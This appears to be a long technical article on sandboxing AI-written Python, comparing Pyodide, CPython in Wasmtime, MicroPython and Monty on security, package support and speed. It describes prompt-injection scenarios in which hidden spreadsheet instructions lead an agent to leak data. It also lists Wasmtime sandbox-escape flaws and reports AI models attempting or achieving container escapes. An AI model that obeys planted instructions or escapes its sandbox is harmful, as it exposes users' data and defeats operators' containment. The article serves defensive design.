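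These statements cover only some of the flaws and only up to their dates. An attack might also be hard to notice. In n8n, for example, an attacker would sign in with a real account and run a Python script, which is normal use of the product. The attacker could then use stolen access tokens to reach other services through connections that look legitimate. The lack of reported attacks is reassuring about the past, but it isn't a reason to keep using an unpatched version.

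### Putting the data outside the boundary

Several of these makers ended up relying on a boundary outside the interpreter. n8n offers a separate container for its runner, Grist recommends gVisor, and Hugging Face directs developers to Docker or cloud services. Such a boundary protects only what is outside it. n8n's old container also held the database connection, and Terrarium's could reach other services on its network, so code could do serious harm without leaving either container.

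The container for the agent that analyses sales figures needs the uploaded spreadsheet and the Python packages, but no passwords or general network access. If it holds only what it needs, code that escapes from Pyodide can reach only the spreadsheet it could already read.

On build servers, Tokarev and Pearl recommend running Pyodide builds in temporary containers with no network access and short-lived credentials. A hostile test could still change the finished package if it has access to it, so the maintainer should test a copy and publish the original from a separate job. Only that job needs the publishing credentials.

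Hugging Face and n8n dropped Pyodide once they had alternatives with an outer boundary. Grist still supports it for compatibility and for servers where gVisor can't run.

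## Running Python in Wasmtime without a JavaScript host

All seven products that Tokarev and Pearl escaped from ran the Python interpreter in a JavaScript runtime. A developer can avoid JavaScript by running CPython's WASI build in Wasmtime. WASI is the standard set of system functions for Wasm programs. Wasmtime is a library, so a developer can install it with `pip` and run the sandbox inside a Python application's own process. Without the JavaScript runtime, hostile code can attack only WASI's functions, any host functions the developer adds, and Wasmtime itself.

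### One run of CPython

Pydantic tested this arrangement with CPython 3.14.7. The build is a 13 MB download that unpacks to about 54 MB, including the standard library.

Before deployment, the developer uses Wasmtime to compile `python.wasm` to native machine code and saves the result as a `.cwasm` file. Loading this file is much faster than compiling the module again. Because the file contains machine code that runs directly on the server, the developer should keep it somewhere that sandboxed code can't write.

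For each run, the application creates a store, the object in which Wasmtime keeps one program's memory and other state. It also chooses what the program can see. To rank the regions in `sales.csv`, it might use these settings:

| Setting | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | `python -c`, then the model's ten lines | The program to run |
| Directory `/` | The unpacked Python build, read-only | Access to the standard library |
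| Directory `/data` | A folder that holds only `sales.csv`, read-only | Access to the user's file |
| `PYTHONHOME` | `/` | The location of the standard library |
| Standard output | A file or buffer that the application reads | The ranking |

The application then calls the module's start function. CPython loads its standard library, runs the ten lines and exits. The application reads the ranking and discards the store. The next run gets new memory, so its code can't read variables that an earlier user's code left behind.

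Files remain after a Wasmtime store is discarded, so both directories in the table are read-only. If `/` were writable, hostile code could change a standard library module that every later run imports. MCP Run Python's first version had the same weakness in its package folder.

The program can also read only the environment variables in its settings, here just `PYTHONHOME`. It can't read a database password in the application's own environment unless the developer copies it into those settings.

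### What the code can't reach

In Pydantic's tests of the WASI build, `ctypes` doesn't import. Opening a network socket or starting another program raises an `OSError`, and starting a thread raises a `RuntimeError`.

These gaps remove the routes that code has used to escape from Pyodide. Without JavaScript, there is no `js` module. Python receives no proxies for host objects, so it can't follow their properties to reach other objects. Without `ctypes`, it also has no ready-made way to call compiled functions in the interpreter.

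The developer doesn't need an import denylist either. In Pyodide, code that recovered a blocked module could use it to reach the host. In Wasmtime, the model's code can import `os` and inspect every object in the interpreter, but it still has access only to the directories, environment variables and output that the application provided. Even if hostile Python exploited a bug in CPython's C code and took over the whole interpreter, it could reach the host only through the same WASI functions.

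Suppose the hidden instructions in row 900 lead the model to write code that tries to send the sales figures to a stranger. The code can read the figures, but it has no network connection. As in the browser, its output still can't be trusted.

Pydantic rates this arrangement's security as "strict", the same as Monty's, and Pyodide's as "poor". Because the company has an interest in Monty, its favorable rating of this arrangement is more convincing than its poor rating of Pyodide.

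Some legitimate code fails for the same reasons that hostile code does. A library that starts threads won't work, and packages with compiled parts need their own WASI builds.

CPython may gain networking when it moves to WASI 0.3. If it does, developers who upgrade will have to check what network access their application grants. Wasmtime's WASI 0.3 sockets have already had a flaw that let a program send data to addresses from which the application had allowed it only to receive, according to *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime* on stack.watch, a site that collects vulnerability records. Wasmtime's developers fixed the flaw in November 2026.

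### Limiting memory

Wasmtime can cap a program's linear memory. If the model's code builds a list that would exceed the cap, the memory stops growing and CPython normally raises a `MemoryError`. Pydantic's maintainers could not find a good way to cap memory in Deno.

The cap doesn't cover memory that Wasmtime allocates outside the sandbox to serve the program's requests. A Wasmtime advisory, reproduced in the security tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS, describes a flaw from early 2026 that let a program exhaust the host's resources through WASI. Updated releases have settings that prevent this, but Wasmtime turns them on by default only from version 42, so an application on an older release line has to set them itself.

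### Why fuel is hard to set

Wasmtime's fuel limit stops an endless loop after the same number of Wasm operations, however busy the server is. That number is hard to choose because CPython may need a handful of operations or many millions to run one line of Python. CPython also uses fuel to start up and import libraries before it reaches the model's first calculation.

The examples in *LLM WASM Sandbox*, a PyPI package that runs CPython 3.11 in Wasmtime, show how widely fuel limits can vary. Its example for model-written code allows 500 million units of fuel, 32 MB of memory and 100 KB of output. In another example, a script that imports openpyxl, a library for Excel files, and creates an empty workbook uses 82.5% of its allowance. The package suggests 15 billion units for similar work, 30 times the limit in the first example. The spreadsheet agent might fail before reading any rows under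 the smaller limit, but the larger one would let an endless loop run 30 times as long.

The package reports the fuel each script used, so a developer can run some ordinary tasks and set the initial fuel limit at a few times the highest result. The developer will need to check the limit again after changing the Python version or packages.

Wasmtime also offers a time-based interrupt called epoch interruption. The application advances a counter at regular intervals, and the compiled program checks it and stops once the counter passes a deadline. A limit of ten seconds is much easier to choose than a number of operations, but a script that finishes on a quiet server may fail on a busy one. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* notes that the feature is off by default.

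Both mechanisms act on Wasm code while it runs, but a script that sleeps for an hour is waiting inside a host function, where it uses almost no fuel and doesn't check the counter. The limits have also had bugs, and stack.watch lists two from October 2026. One let a specially built module run far longer than its fuel should have allowed, and the other let a program make the host do long calculations that used no fuel.

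As with Deno, the application therefore needs to run the sandbox in a child process that it can end after a fixed time. The separate process also prevents a bug that crashes Wasmtime from crashing the application, which would happen if Wasmtime ran inside the application's own process, as it does in Pydantic's tests.

### Keeping variables between runs

CPython's WASI build starts, runs one program and exits. If an agent loads a spreadsheet in one step, the rows are no longer in memory when it tries to group them in the next.

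In its speed tests, Pydantic got around this by rerunning all the earlier commands before each new one. This gives correct results for pure calculation, but it can do harm once the code has tools. If the third step sent an email, rerunning it before the fourth would send a second copy.

Liu and colleagues solved a similar problem in ToolPro, which must rerun a program after repairing an error in it. ToolPro's runtime records the reply to every completed call that changed something. When the repaired program makes the same call again, the runtime returns the recorded reply instead of contacting the service. The runtime still repeats calls that only read data. If the repair changed any completed calls or their order, ToolPro stops replaying and goes back to making calls one at a time.

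LLM WASM Sandbox can instead save a session's variables and restore them for the next run. Willison chose to keep the interpreter running.

### How micropython-wasm works

Willison released an early test version of micropython-wasm, his MicroPython sandbox, in June 2026. He uses it in Datasette Agent, an assistant for exploring databases. The assistant writes a short script, runs it in the sandbox and shows the user the output.

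Willison's Wasm build of MicroPython, like CPython's, has a single entry point that starts the interpreter, runs some code and stops. To keep variables alive between runs, he gave the interpreter a small loop that never finishes. The loop calls a host function to get the next piece of code. The function waits, if necessary, until the application submits some, then returns it as text. MicroPython runs the code, and the loop calls another host function to report whether it worked.

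In Willison's example, the application submits three pieces of code in turn. The first sets `x = 10` and prints `x`, the second runs `x += 5` and prints `x` again, and the third prints `x * 2`. The output is 10, 15 and 30 because all three pieces run in the same interpreter, so `x` keeps its value between them.

Wasmtime runs the whole session as one long call. To give each piece of code its own fuel limit, the application has to reset the fuel before submitting the next piece.

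Changes that hostile code makes to a persistent interpreter also persist between runs. The problem was worse in MCP Run Python, where Python code could alter the JavaScript that served other users. Python in micropython-wasm can't alter the application's functions, because they are outside the sandbox and only data crosses the boundary. But hostile code could still interfere with the loop or report false results, so each user should have a separate session.

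Willison doesn't consider himself a C programmer, but he read the 78 lines of agent-written C that support the host functions, had two models explain them to him and ran many tests.

Willison's default is 20 million units of fuel, one twenty-fifth of LLM WASM Sandbox's lower figure, though the two aren't directly comparable because MicroPython is a much smaller interpreter. He demonstrates the limit with a loop that keeps adding text to a string. The program stops, but the error message shows only that it exited with code 1. That isn't enough information for an agent to choose between fixing a mistake and writing a faster program.

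Willison does not yet recommend the package to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. He hopes companies with professional security teams will adopt the approach and publish their own versions.

He also challenged GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it hadn't succeeded when he wrote. The test is useful, but it is weak evidence of safety because a failed attempt doesn't rule out a way to escape. Newer models are also better at finding ways out. In July 2026, Willison's *16 posts tagged “python” and “sandboxing”* recorded that an OpenAI model had broken out of a container during a cybersecurity evaluation.

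### Escapes from Wasmtime in 2025 and 2026

Willison's view that a flaw in his C code could cause nothing worse than an error assumes that Wasmtime has no serious flaws. That assumption looked safe in 2025. GitLab's list for that year contains two ways to crash the host and a mistake in how Wasmtime let host code use shared memory, but no sandbox escapes. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime CLI is vulnerable to host panic through its fd_renumber function* states that one of the crashes couldn't let a program out of the sandbox. Crichton (2025), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-10-07*, rated the worst flaw in that release as low severity, and gave the same rating to the releases of 24 October and 11 November.

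The following year was very different. By 13 November 2026, stack.watch had counted 62 vulnerabilities, compared with three in 2025. Most of those it describes let a program crash the host or use up its memory. Seven of the year's flaws could have allowed an escape:

| Flaw | Severity | Faulty part | Affected setups | Crafted Wasm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34971 | 9.0 | Cranelift, the default compiler | ARM processors, with 64-bit memories and Spectre protections off | Yes |
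| CVE-2026-34987 | 9.0 | Winch, an optional compiler | Applications that chose Winch; demonstrated only on ARM | Yes |
| CVE-2026-115384 | 9.4 | Asynchronous calls between components | Applications that run untrusted components | Yes |
| CVE-2026-115889 | 9.9 | Cranelift | Any processor, in versions before 43 without the fix | Yes, or an extremely large function |
| CVE-2026-115893 | 9.9 | Cranelift | ARM processors, with default settings | Yes |
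| CVE-2026-115392 | 8.8 | WASI file access | macOS and older Linux kernels | No |
| CVE-2026-118688 | 8.8 | WASI file access | macOS and FreeBSD | No |

Components, in the third row, are a newer format for packaging Wasm programs. Spectre, in the first row, is a family of attacks that infer secrets from how a processor runs code. Wasmtime's protections against it are on by default, and JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* notes that they also block the flaw in that row. OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) describes Winch as a non-default choice. The two April escapes therefore affected few ordinary installations, but two of the October compiler flaws affected default settings.

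Better searching explains at least part of the increase. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced 12 advisories at once, 11 of them for bugs that Wasmtime's developers had found with language models. They had several agents look for bugs in the most sensitive code and confirm each one by reproducing it. The search lasted three weeks and found nothing new in the third week, but the five escapes in the October records show that the code still had bugs.

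The April search also revealed a gap in the project's mathematical checks. Researchers had formally verified the rules Cranelift uses to translate Wasm into machine code, but nobody had updated the verification after a change in version 32 introduced the ARM flaw. When the developers updated it, it found the same bug.

Other runtimes have similar problems. stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance Bytecodealliance* lists a November 2026 flaw in WAMR, a lightweight runtime for small devices, in which a crafted module could write past its linear memory into the host's memory.

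### Which of these flaws model-written Python could use

The severity scores are based on an attacker who can supply the Wasm program. In a Python sandbox, the developer supplies that program, which is the interpreter, and the model supplies only Python source for it to run. An attacker can exploit the branching flaw, CVE-2026-115893, only if the module contains an instruction with more than about 256,000 possible destinations. Python code can't add instructions to the module, so a CPython build without such an instruction isn't exposed to this flaw.

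This protection isn't complete. If Wasmtime wrongly compiles an instruction already in the module, a bug in CPython could let hostile code exploit the error by passing that instruction unexpected values. The attacker would need flaws in both CPython and Wasmtime. The protection is weaker for a system like ToolPro, which compiles each model-written program into a new module.

The two file-access flaws are more dangerous for Python sandboxes because ordinary file operations could trigger them. Both involve symbolic links, files that point to other files or folders. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* describes the first, CVE-2026-115392, which let code with write access to at least one directory read and change any file that the host process could. The second let such code move folders from the host into its own directory. A Mac running Wasmtime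 48.0.0, the combination in Pydantic's tests, was vulnerable to the second flaw if the program had a writable directory.

Read-only access wasn't always reliable either. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package* describes two more flaws from 2026. One let a program erase the contents of files it was only supposed to read, if it could make other changes in their directory. The other let a program overwrite a read-only file by linking to it from a writable directory. Many agents need a writable directory for finished files, so an application could easily meet the conditions for the second flaw.

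The settings in the earlier table would have avoided most of this, because neither directory is writable and the code prints the ranking to standard output. The developer would still have to make sure that the directories contained no symbolic links, since the first flaw could let even code with read-only access follow one out of the directory. If an agent has to produce files, the developer can give it an empty temporary directory and run Wasmtime in a child process under an account with few permissions. Code that escaped could then access only what that account can.

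### Host functions that do too much

An upgrade fixes a flaw in Wasmtime, but it doesn't help if the developer has given sandboxed code a function that is too powerful. Suppose an agent's sandbox has a host function that runs any database query. Hidden instructions in a spreadsheet could lead the model to write code that reads every customer's record. The attack would work on any processor and on a fully patched Wasmtime, because the code would be using the function as designed.

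For most developers, a careless host function is probably a greater danger than the seven Wasmtime escapes, because it can be exploited without the conditions those escapes needed. Five of them required a crafted program, and the other two depended on the operating system and on access to files.

One feature Willison plans for Datasette could work without any host functions in the sandbox. He wants users to be able to schedule a job that downloads data from an approved address, reformats it with a little custom code and adds the result to a table. The application can download the data, pass it to the sandbox as text, and check the returned rows before inserting them. The custom code then only converts text to text, so hostile code could corrupt those rows but couldn't choose the address or read another table.

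Agents with a wider range of tasks need more than that, and even ToolPro's read and write labels don't show whether a call is harmful. If an agent may look up customers and send emails, hostile code can email the whole customer list to a stranger with every call correctly labelled. To prevent that, the developer has to restrict the functions themselves, for example by allowing email only to the user who asked for the report.

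## Which Python packages work in WebAssembly

Most of the Python language works in Wasm, but many of the packages people use with it don't, or work only after someone has rebuilt them. This matters because the spreadsheet agent's script probably begins with `import pandas`, and if that line fails, the sandbox's isolation is of little use.

Developers share packages as wheels, which are prebuilt archives that an installer downloads, usually from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and unpacks. A pure-Python wheel contains only Python source, so any compatible interpreter can run it. NumPy, which does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, is written largely in C. Each of its Linux wheels contains machine code for one kind of processor, which a Wasm runtime can't execute, so someone has to compile the C again for Wasm. Many other packages that a model would choose for analysing data also contain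 compiled code, including SciPy, scikit-learn and pandas, which also uses NumPy.

Recompiling C code for WebAssembly can expose problems that ordinary processors tolerate. Chatham explains that many C packages define functions that take fewer arguments than Python passes to them. Most platforms ignore the extra arguments, but WebAssembly checks the function's type and stops the program if it doesn't match the call. CPython's Emscripten build now corrects the arguments before the call, so package authors don't have to rewrite their functions.

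### What determines whether a package works

| Kind of package | Examples | What happens in Pyodide |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Python | openpyxl, seaborn | The ordinary wheel works if the packages it depends on do |
| Compiled, with a Pyodide build | NumPy, pandas, SciPy, Polars, Pillow | The package works once the application has loaded it |
| Compiled, with no Pyodide build yet | A company's own C or Rust package | Someone has to build a wheel first |
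| Dependent on threads, other programs, raw sockets or a GPU | Selenium, which starts and controls a web browser; libraries that need an NVIDIA graphics card | All or part of the package fails |

Some packages work only partly. Some features of Panel and the plotting library Bokeh fail because they start background threads, according to *Known Limitations* from panel-live, a tool that runs Python dashboards in the browser. pandas can read a CSV file in a browser, but it can't query a database if the database's driver has to open a socket.

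### From Pyodide's own collection to PyPI

Until 2026, Pyodide's maintainers built most of the compiled packages themselves. Chatham (2025) counted 255 of them in *PEP 783*, including OpenCV for images and the cryptography library. About 60 packages, among them NumPy and pandas, also tested their own code against Pyodide. But their developers couldn't publish Pyodide wheels on PyPI, which had no way to label them, so they had to use other hosting services.

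The collection later grew to more than 300 packages. According to the release announcement for Pyodide 314.0, quoted in *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide* (Willison, 2026), the maintainers had to review every new package by hand, which was a significant burden on them and a major bottleneck for everyone else.

PEP 783 proposed a standard label for Wasm wheels. Python's developers accepted it in April 2026, and PyPI added support on 21 April. When Pyodide 314.0 came out in June, its maintainers announced that package authors could publish Wasm wheels on PyPI in the same way as wheels for Windows or Linux.

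Willison tried this with Luau, a small programming language from Roblox. He had compiled it to Wasm in March but had no easy way to distribute the result. In June, he used a coding agent to package it and publish it to PyPI. The 276 KB wheel installs in Pyodide with one line of Python.

Willison also searched PyPI's public data for other packages with the new label and found 28, less than eight weeks after PyPI began accepting them. The list includes onnx, a library for exchanging machine-learning models, and pydantic_core, the compiled part of Pydantic's validation library. It also includes his own package and one that appears from its name to be only a test. The number has probably grown since then, but nobody seems to have published a later count.

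The 28 packages don't replace Pyodide's collection. They don't include NumPy or pandas, which Pyodide's maintainers still offered through their own channel on anaconda.org, a package hosting site. The change therefore made little immediate difference to an agent that analyses sales figures. It matters more to developers of specialised packages, who no longer have to wait for Pyodide's maintainers to accept their work.

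### Platform tags

The label is part of the wheel's filename. Anaconda's *numpy*, the page for Pyodide's NumPy builds, includes this file:

`numpy-2.4.3-cp314-cp314-pyemscripten_2026_0_wasm32.whl`

After the package's name and version, `cp314` stands for CPython 3.14. It appears twice, once for the Python version and once for the binary interface that compiled packages use to work with it. The rest is the platform tag, which an installer compares with the interpreter it is running in. Pyodide's *Platform Tags & Compatibility* links each platform to one version of Python and one version of the Emscripten compiler:

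| Python | Platform | Emscripten |
|---|---|---|
| 3.12 | 2024_0 | 3.1.58 |
| 3.13 | 2025_0 | 4.0.9 |
| 3.14 | 2026_0 | 5.0.3 |

A wheel compiled for one row causes errors when it loads or runs with either of the others. Pure-Python wheels work with all three.

The restriction comes from Emscripten. Two pieces of compiled code can work together only if they use the same conventions for details such as how functions pass arguments. A participant in the online discussion of *PEP 783* explained that Emscripten doesn't guarantee this even between versions 5.0.1 and 5.0.2, which are in principle unrelated platforms. Chatham and van Kemenade explain in a later revision of the proposal that Emscripten's developers mainly expect people to compile a whole program at once, but a Pyodide package's author may compile it months after the interpreter, on another machine.

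Pyodide's developers settled on one platform, with a fixed Emscripten version and settings, for each yearly Python release. Package authors would have to keep rebuilding their wheels if Pyodide adopted every new Emscripten version, but Pyodide would miss bug fixes and new browser features if it never changed versions. The développers put the year in the platform's tag instead of the Python version because other programs built with the same Emscripten version and settings can use the platform too.

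A developer therefore can't freely combine versions. According to xlwings, which can run Python in Excel through Pyodide, the Pyodide release determines both the Python version and the versions of packages such as pandas. On Pyodide's Anaconda channel, moving from Python 3.13 to 3.14 also means moving from NumPy 2.2.5 to 2.4.3. Anaconda's *pandas* lists pandas 3.0.2 for Python 3.14. A model may have learned mostly from code for older versions, so it helps to put the installed version numbers in its instructions.

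### The work that moves to package authors

Pydantic called its build process "pretty convoluted". Each Python version required specific versions of Emscripten and the Rust compiler. For Python 3.12 and 3.13, Pydantic's usual build tool still used an old tag, and Pydantic had to override the tag because PyPI would have rejected it.

When testing in Pyodide, Pydantic had to leave out tools that don't work there, such as `pytest-timeout`, and it advises other package authors to skip tests that need threads or additional processes. A package's WebAssembly wheel on PyPI may therefore support fewer features than the same version does on Linux.

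Pydantic already published 119 wheels for a single release of its compiled library, so adding a few for Pyodide made little difference. A volunteer who maintains a small package has less reason to build them, especially if few users run the package in a browser. Now that Pyodide's maintainers no longer have to build every package themselves, the supply depends on how many package authors think the work is worthwhile.

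### Gaps in the standard library

Pyodide leaves out parts of Python's standard library to reduce the download and because they wouldn't work in Wasm. Chatham's list of omitted modules includes `tkinter` and `turtle`, which open windows on a desktop, `curses`, which controls a text terminal, and `venv`, which creates virtual environments. A script that analyses a spreadsheet rarely needs any of these. Cloudflare, which runs customers' Python programs in Pyodide on its own servers, reports that most of CPython's test suite passes and that developers mostly needn't worry about differences.

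Threads and processes cause more trouble because a script can import `threading` and `multiprocessing` and fail only when it uses them. According to panel-live, starting a thread raises `RuntimeError: can't start new thread`, and starting another program raises an `OSError` with the message that Emscripten does not support processes.

Emscripten supports threads, but Chatham says that using them with Emscripten's dynamic loader is experimental and may cause crashes. Pyodide needs the loader for compiled packages, so its developers gave up threads, and PEP 783 forbids compiled packages from using Emscripten's thread support.

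Ordinary network sockets don't work in a browser. Pyodide 314.0 has experimental support for them under Node.js, which could make database drivers usable there. A developer who uses this support for untrusted code gives that code another way to reach the network besides the host's JavaScript.

### WASI has no shared supply of compiled packages

Pure-Python packages also work in CPython's WASI build if the application puts them in a directory that the sandbox can read. Compiled packages are much harder to add. Cannon, who maintains Python's WASI support, released a prototype of a packaged WASI build in July 2026 and explained in *WASI distribution PoC* that it has no compiled extension modules because WASI doesn't support dynamic loading. A developer who wants NumPy therefore has to compile it into the interpreter and repeat the work for each new version.

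Compiled code for WASI has the same compatibility problem as code for Emscripten. Cannon explains in PEP 816 that code built with one version of the WASI SDK, the tools for compiling C programs to WASI, is not guaranteed to work with another. From Python 3.15 on, each Python release will therefore keep the SDK version in use at its first beta. This gives package authors a fixed target, as the yearly platforms do for Pyodide.

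*State of WASI support for CPython* (2026) lists Cannon's plans as of March 2026, when WASI still needed its own platform tag. He wanted to package the WASI build for distribution, then propose a tag, then turn to the C libraries that parts of Python's standard library need, such as zlib, which compresses data. An agent that reads Excel `.xlsx` files needs an interpreter built with zlib, even if it uses a pure-Python package such as openpyxl, because the contents of these files are normally compressed. Network sockets were last because they depend on WASI 0.3 and its support for threads.

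In early November 2026, Python's developers opened a discussion about releasing WASI builds along with CPython. Official builds would save other developers from compiling the interpreter themselves, but they wouldn't include NumPy or pandas. Volunteers have built a few compiled packages for WASI, though by late 2025 they were looking for someone to take over the work.

The choice of sandbox therefore limits what the agent can do. Pyodide provides pandas, but it also includes the bridge to JavaScript. With CPython in Wasmtime, the model has to analyse the spreadsheet with Python's built-in `csv` and `statistics` modules unless the developer builds something better. Those modules are enough to total sales by region, but fitting a statistical model with them would be tedious. Monty, Pydantic's interpreter, supports no third-party packages.

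### A script that imports a missing package

An agent might run in Pyodide with pandas and Matplotlib installed and no network access. A user asks for a chart of sales by region, and the model writes:

```python
import pandas as pd
import seaborn as sns

sales = pd.read_csv("/data/sales.csv")
chart = sns.barplot(data=sales, x="region", y="amount", estimator="sum")
chart.figure.savefig("/tmp/chart.png")
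```

seaborn is a popular charting package and would work in Pyodide, but the developer hasn't installed it. Python stops at the second line:

```text
ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'seaborn'
```

The application returns this message to the model, which can draw the same chart with the packages it has:

```python
import pandas as pd
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

sales = pd.read_csv("/data/sales.csv")
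sales.groupby("region")["amount"].sum().plot.bar()
plt.savefig("/tmp/chart.png")
```

Correcting the mistake takes one more request to the model and one more run. A package list in the model's instructions could have prevented it, and the application could also check the script's imports against that list before running it.

An import check doesn't catch every incompatibility. If the model's script uses threads to process several files at once, the imports succeed but the script fails partway through. By then it may already have called one of the agent's tools, and a rerun could repeat the call. The fix is usually easy, because an ordinary loop can process the files one after another.

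A rewrite can also make the answer worse without causing an error. If the model can't import a forecasting library, it might write its own simple forecast that ignores seasonal changes, and the user would still get a plausible chart. An application can reduce this risk by telling the model to include a note when it has replaced a missing package with a simpler method.

Pydantic compares how quickly different sandboxes run a series of commands and describes which packages each supports, but it doesn't measure how often model-written scripts fail because a package is missing. That rate will depend on the agent's tasks and the packages its developer has chosen. A developer can count `ModuleNotFoundError` messages in the agent's logs and add the packages that are most often missing.

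### Installing packages on demand

Pyodide's installer, `micropip`, can fetch a missing package while Python is running. A developer explained in the discussion of *PEP 783* that applications usually call it from JavaScript before the main Python program starts. Some interactive consoles also call it when the user imports a package from Pyodide's own collection, so `import numpy` is enough to install NumPy.

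This is convenient for a model, but it needs network access, which the tighter Deno design blocks so that hostile code cannot send data out. The same problem arises in every browser session, because Pyodide downloads and unpacks its packages each time it starts. An application that hosts its own copies of the packages, as Open WebUI does, needs to allow only one address for package downloads.

An agent that needs more packages can ask the application for them by name. The application checks each name against an approved list, downloads the wheel outside the sandbox and passes it in as a file, so the sandbox never needs a network connection. The user may have to wait a little longer, and someone has to maintain the list.

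The list matters because a model can also ask for a package that doesn't exist. It might combine two real names, or assume that a package has the same name as the module it provides, when the imaging package Pillow, for instance, provides a module called `PIL`. Installing from PyPI normally fails if nobody has registered the name. But in what security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker who notices that models often invent a particular name can publish a hostile package under it and wait for an agent to install it.

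Inside the sandbox, a hostile package starts with the same access as the model's code, which an attacker might already control through prompt injection. The package is more dangerous because it can reach any agent whose model makes the same mistake, without the attacker having to send each one a malicious spreadsheet. It can also affect later sessions if the application keeps downloaded packages in a shared folder.

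Tokarev and Pearl recommend removing `ctypes`, but a hostile compiled package can get around this because its own code is already compiled. Chatham notes that Emscripten can load compiled code containing its own JavaScript functions, though they behave differently from those built into the interpreter. A developer who has removed `ctypes` should therefore not let untrusted code choose which compiled wheels to install.

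Chatham's 2025 draft of PEP 783 stated that the proposal had no security implications. That is reasonable for the tag itself, since PyPI already let anyone publish pure-Python packages that Pyodide could install. But package authors can now also publish compiled packages without going through Pyodide's maintainers. Previously, a maintainer reviewed compiled packages before they reached the interpreter, though perhaps not for hostile code.

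The draft also recommends testing a wheel by importing it into Pyodide, and claims that this carries no security risk because Pyodide can run in a strongly sandboxed environment. That claim is too confident, because package authors often run such tests under Node.js, where Tokarev and Pearl showed that code could escape from cibuildwheel's Pyodide tests.

An approved list should include each wheel's exact version and its hash, a short value computed from the file's contents, so that the application can reject an altered file. An encrypted connection isn't always enough. According to the changelog for Pyodide's build tool, the installer in a Pyodide virtual environment on a Mac might still have trusted a compromised certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for websites' identities) until October 2026. An attacker with a false certificate from that authority could have impersonated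 a package site, but an altered wheel would have had a different hash.

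## Start-up time, execution speed and memory

Packages also add to the time a sandbox needs before it can run anything. Developers have to weigh that delay separately from execution speed and from the memory the interpreter occupies while it stays open, because a sandbox can do well on one and badly on another. In Pydantic's tests, Pyodide was the slowest system to start, but once running it handled commands faster than every other system except Monty, Pydantic's own interpreter.

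### Before the first line runs

The browser first has to download Pyodide. The charting-library paper *Pluot* (2026) puts the core at 6.4 MB, plus more files for each package the code imports. On a 10-megabit connection, the core alone takes about five seconds. The browser then compiles the Wasm module to machine code, CPython starts, and Pyodide unpacks the packages and loads their compiled parts. Chatham notes that an application can download other files while the module compiles, so fetching the user's spreadsheet need not add to the wait.

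Pyodide can take a long time to start when it has to load large packages. *Every IVUS Frame in Its Place* (Menon and Adhyapak, 2026) describes a browser tool that helps cardiologists match ultrasound images to X-rays. The tool loads NumPy, SciPy, scikit-image and OpenCV into Pyodide 0.27.7. In Chrome on a 2021 MacBook Pro with an M1 Max processor, this took 31 to 35 seconds on the first visit and 15 seconds on later ones, when the browser already had the files but had to repeat the rest of the work. The tool hides some of the delay by loading Python while the user is choosing videos.

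A server can keep the files on its own disk, so the remaining start-up work is compiling the module and starting CPython. Pydantic timed these steps for CPython in Wasmtime. Getting a first result took about 340 ms when Wasmtime compiled the module from scratch, 95 ms when it used its cache and 16 ms when the developer had compiled the module in advance. Loading the compiled file accounts for 1.5 ms of the 16, and most of the rest is CPython starting up. The application should load that file once and reuse it, because loading it again while an earlier run was still in memory would have added about 200 ms to each command.

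The downloads differ in size too, though a server needs each of them only once:

| Sandbox | Download |
|---|---|
| Pyodide in a browser | 6.4 MB, plus packages |
| Pyodide in Deno | About 12 MB for Pyodide and 50 MB for Deno |
| CPython for WASI | 13 MB, or about 54 MB unpacked, plus Wasmtime |
| Docker with a minimal Python image | 50 MB, plus Docker itself |
| Monty | About 4.5 MB |

### Pydantic's benchmark

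Pydantic timed how long each system took to provide a new sandbox and return the answer to `1 + 1`. It then timed ten more commands of the kind a simple agent might write, which built a list of orders, defined a function and printed a report. Pydantic took most of the measurements on 3 September 2026, on one laptop with an M3 Max processor. The last column of this table gives the total waiting time for 100 separate sessions, which is the sum of the two times multiplied by 100.

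| System | New sandbox | Ten more commands | 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms | 4 min 34 s |
| Hosted service (Daytona) | 1,500 ms | 400 ms | 3 min 10 s |
| Docker | 195 ms | 700 ms | 90 s |
| Precompiled CPython in Wasmtime | 16 ms | 180 ms | 20 s |
| Monty, with a pool already open | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 0.12 s |

Pydantic sells a commercial version of Monty and puts these results above the installation instructions on the product's web page, *Monty*. But the company also publishes its script and describes its method in detail, so readers can see where the comparison favours its own product.

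Only Monty had a pool of processes waiting and a session that kept its variables. The pool makes little difference to the ranking, since Monty needed only 5 ms to start without one. The persistent session matters more, because the other systems reran the earlier commands with each new one, which turned ten commands into 55. Docker, Wasmtime and the hosted service also had to restart Python each time.

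Pyodide may also have been at a disadvantage. Pydantic tested version 0.28.2, although Pyodide 314.0 had come out in June. It ran Pyodide through the last release of MCP Run Python, which starts Deno twice, the first time only to install packages. Pydantic attributes almost all of the 2,700 ms to loading the Wasm runtime, but a design that installs packages in advance might take less time. Adding NumPy increased the time by about 200 ms.

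The Wasmtime result also looks better than it should, but for a different reason. Wasmtime ran inside the application's own process, which avoided the time needed to start another one. Pydantic took about 30 ms to start an ordinary Python process, so running Wasmtime in a child process, which is safer, would probably take closer to 50 ms for a new sandbox unless the application kept some child processes ready.

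Pydantic took only one sample of each new sandbox other than Monty, so small differences mean little. It later retested Daytona from cloud servers in London and Virginia, where creating the sandbox took 0.5 to 1.1 seconds and the first command took another 0.45 to 1 second. Daytona advertises creation in under 90 ms, which Pydantic couldn't reproduce with the default settings. The difference between Pyodide's 2,700 ms and Wasmtime's 16 ms is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

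### How many commands repay Pyodide's slow start

Once both systems are running, Pyodide is faster per command, averaging 3.5 ms in Pydantic's test compared with 18 ms for Wasmtime. Pyodide took 2,684 ms longer to start, so at 14.5 ms less per command, its total time matches Wasmtime's after about 185 commands.

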